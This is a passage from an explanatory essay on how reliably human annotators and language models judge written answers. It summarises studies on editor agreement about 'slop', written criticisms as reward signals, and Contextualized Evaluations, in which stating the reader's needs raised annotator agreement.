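By AC₁, editors agreed well on factual errors (0.75) and poorly on relevance, tone and structure, but kappa was low for every category. Factual errors were also the least common, so much of the agreement on them came from texts in which neither editor marked any. The table is therefore weaker evidence for marking only factual errors than the AC₁ values suggest.

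Based on this study, language models can't yet replace the editors. GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and its agreement with them was no better than chance.

An overall score, as in ESA, would at least let annotators take faults of tone and structure into account. ESA's score worked well for ranking translation systems, but Shaib and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that it would work as well for general writing. Their study doesn't test this directly, because the editors gave a yes-or-no verdict before marking anything, whereas ESA annotators give a score after marking the errors. The editors might have agreed with each other more if they had listed each text's faults first.

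Choosing the better of two answers may be easier than judging one alone, but experts' choices were still unreliable in some subjects. In Sachdeva and colleagues' study, experts' agreement on the better answer averaged a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law.

A written criticism can also describe a fault in the whole text without tying it to a span. In one example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a person criticises a message to a friend who has lost his job, saying that its relentless optimism brushes his feelings aside. The person quotes two phrases as evidence but is criticising the attitude of the whole message.

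The same work found that even strong models relied on a mistaken or trivial criticism in about 20% to 30% of their correct choices. The researchers therefore gave models in training extra reward when their main criticisms matched a person's, but only if they also chose the better answer. These models chose correctly more often than models rewarded for the choice alone. So developers have tested written criticism as training for models that judge answers, but this doesn't show that it improves the answers themselves.

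### Readers who need different letters

Even careful, well-trained annotators would disagree somewhat about the letter, because the best answer depends on the father's condition and on what the woman wants. A three-month trial stay could be sensible for a father who is merely unsteady but distressing for one with dementia. A woman in this situation might want a recommendation or help talking to her husband.

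Wang and colleagues found that physicians in emergency medicine and obstetrics often preferred different clinical notes from internists, who had recommended the notes' format. The physicians disagreed about how long a note should be and whether it should address other physicians or patients. The researchers reported results only for internal medicine, so the 56.2% measures how well their model predicts internists' preferences.

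The editors in Shaib and colleagues' study also had different standards. For one editor, low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias were all associated with a verdict of slop. For another, only low density was clearly associated with that verdict, and for the third, no single category reliably predicted it.

Adding annotators doesn't help when they disagree because they imagine people with different needs. If half the annotators imagine an unsteady but alert father and give sentence 3 a reward of +1, and the other half imagine a father with dementia and give it −1, the average is 0 however many people label it. The model learns nothing about the trial stay, even though each group's judgement is right for the father it imagined.

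A developer can instead say who the answer is for before anyone judges it. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations* on questions from five datasets used to compare language models. About 76% of the questions they examined were open-ended, and 19% called for an opinion. For a question such as "Is coffee good for you?", language models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, such as that the person has high blood pressure. Each question in the experiment had about nine follow-ups.

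Three people then compared two models' answers to each question. In one condition neither the models nor the people saw the extra information, in another only the people saw it, and in the third both did. The table shows how often a person's choice matched the majority's, so a two-to-one split counts as 67% agreement.

| Models compared | No extra information | People saw it | Models and people saw it |
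|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71% | 74% | 74% |

Agreement rose in every comparison, but only the increase from 66% to 75% was statistically significant. The information helped more when one answer met more of the stated needs than the other, and agreement on those questions was between 77% and 83%. Without the information, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, but when both they and the models had it, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%.

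Stating the needs didn't help people choose between two answers that both met them. For Claude and Llama, the share of ties rose from 4% to 20% when everyone had the information. The two faultless letters posed the same problem, which would probably become more common as models get better at following instructions.

If a prompt doesn't describe the reader, a model will write for an assumed one. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different people. The ratings were highest for readers who were Western, had middle or high incomes, or were young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with Gemini's, so the evidence of bias is tentative, but it is still a reason to doubt that annotators can judge an answer well by imagining a typical reader.

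Before writing the letter, the assistant could ask the woman how much help her father needs, what he wants and why her husband objects. Her replies would partly serve as a source text. If she says that her husband works nights and sleeps during the day, an annotator can fault a letter that ignores this, as a translation annotator can fault an omission. A developer could also turn her replies into criteria for a rubric.

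But her replies can include only what she knows to mention. If her father is unsteady because of his tablets and she doesn't know tablets can do this, an annotator won't learn from her replies that the letter should have included advice for him to see a doctor.
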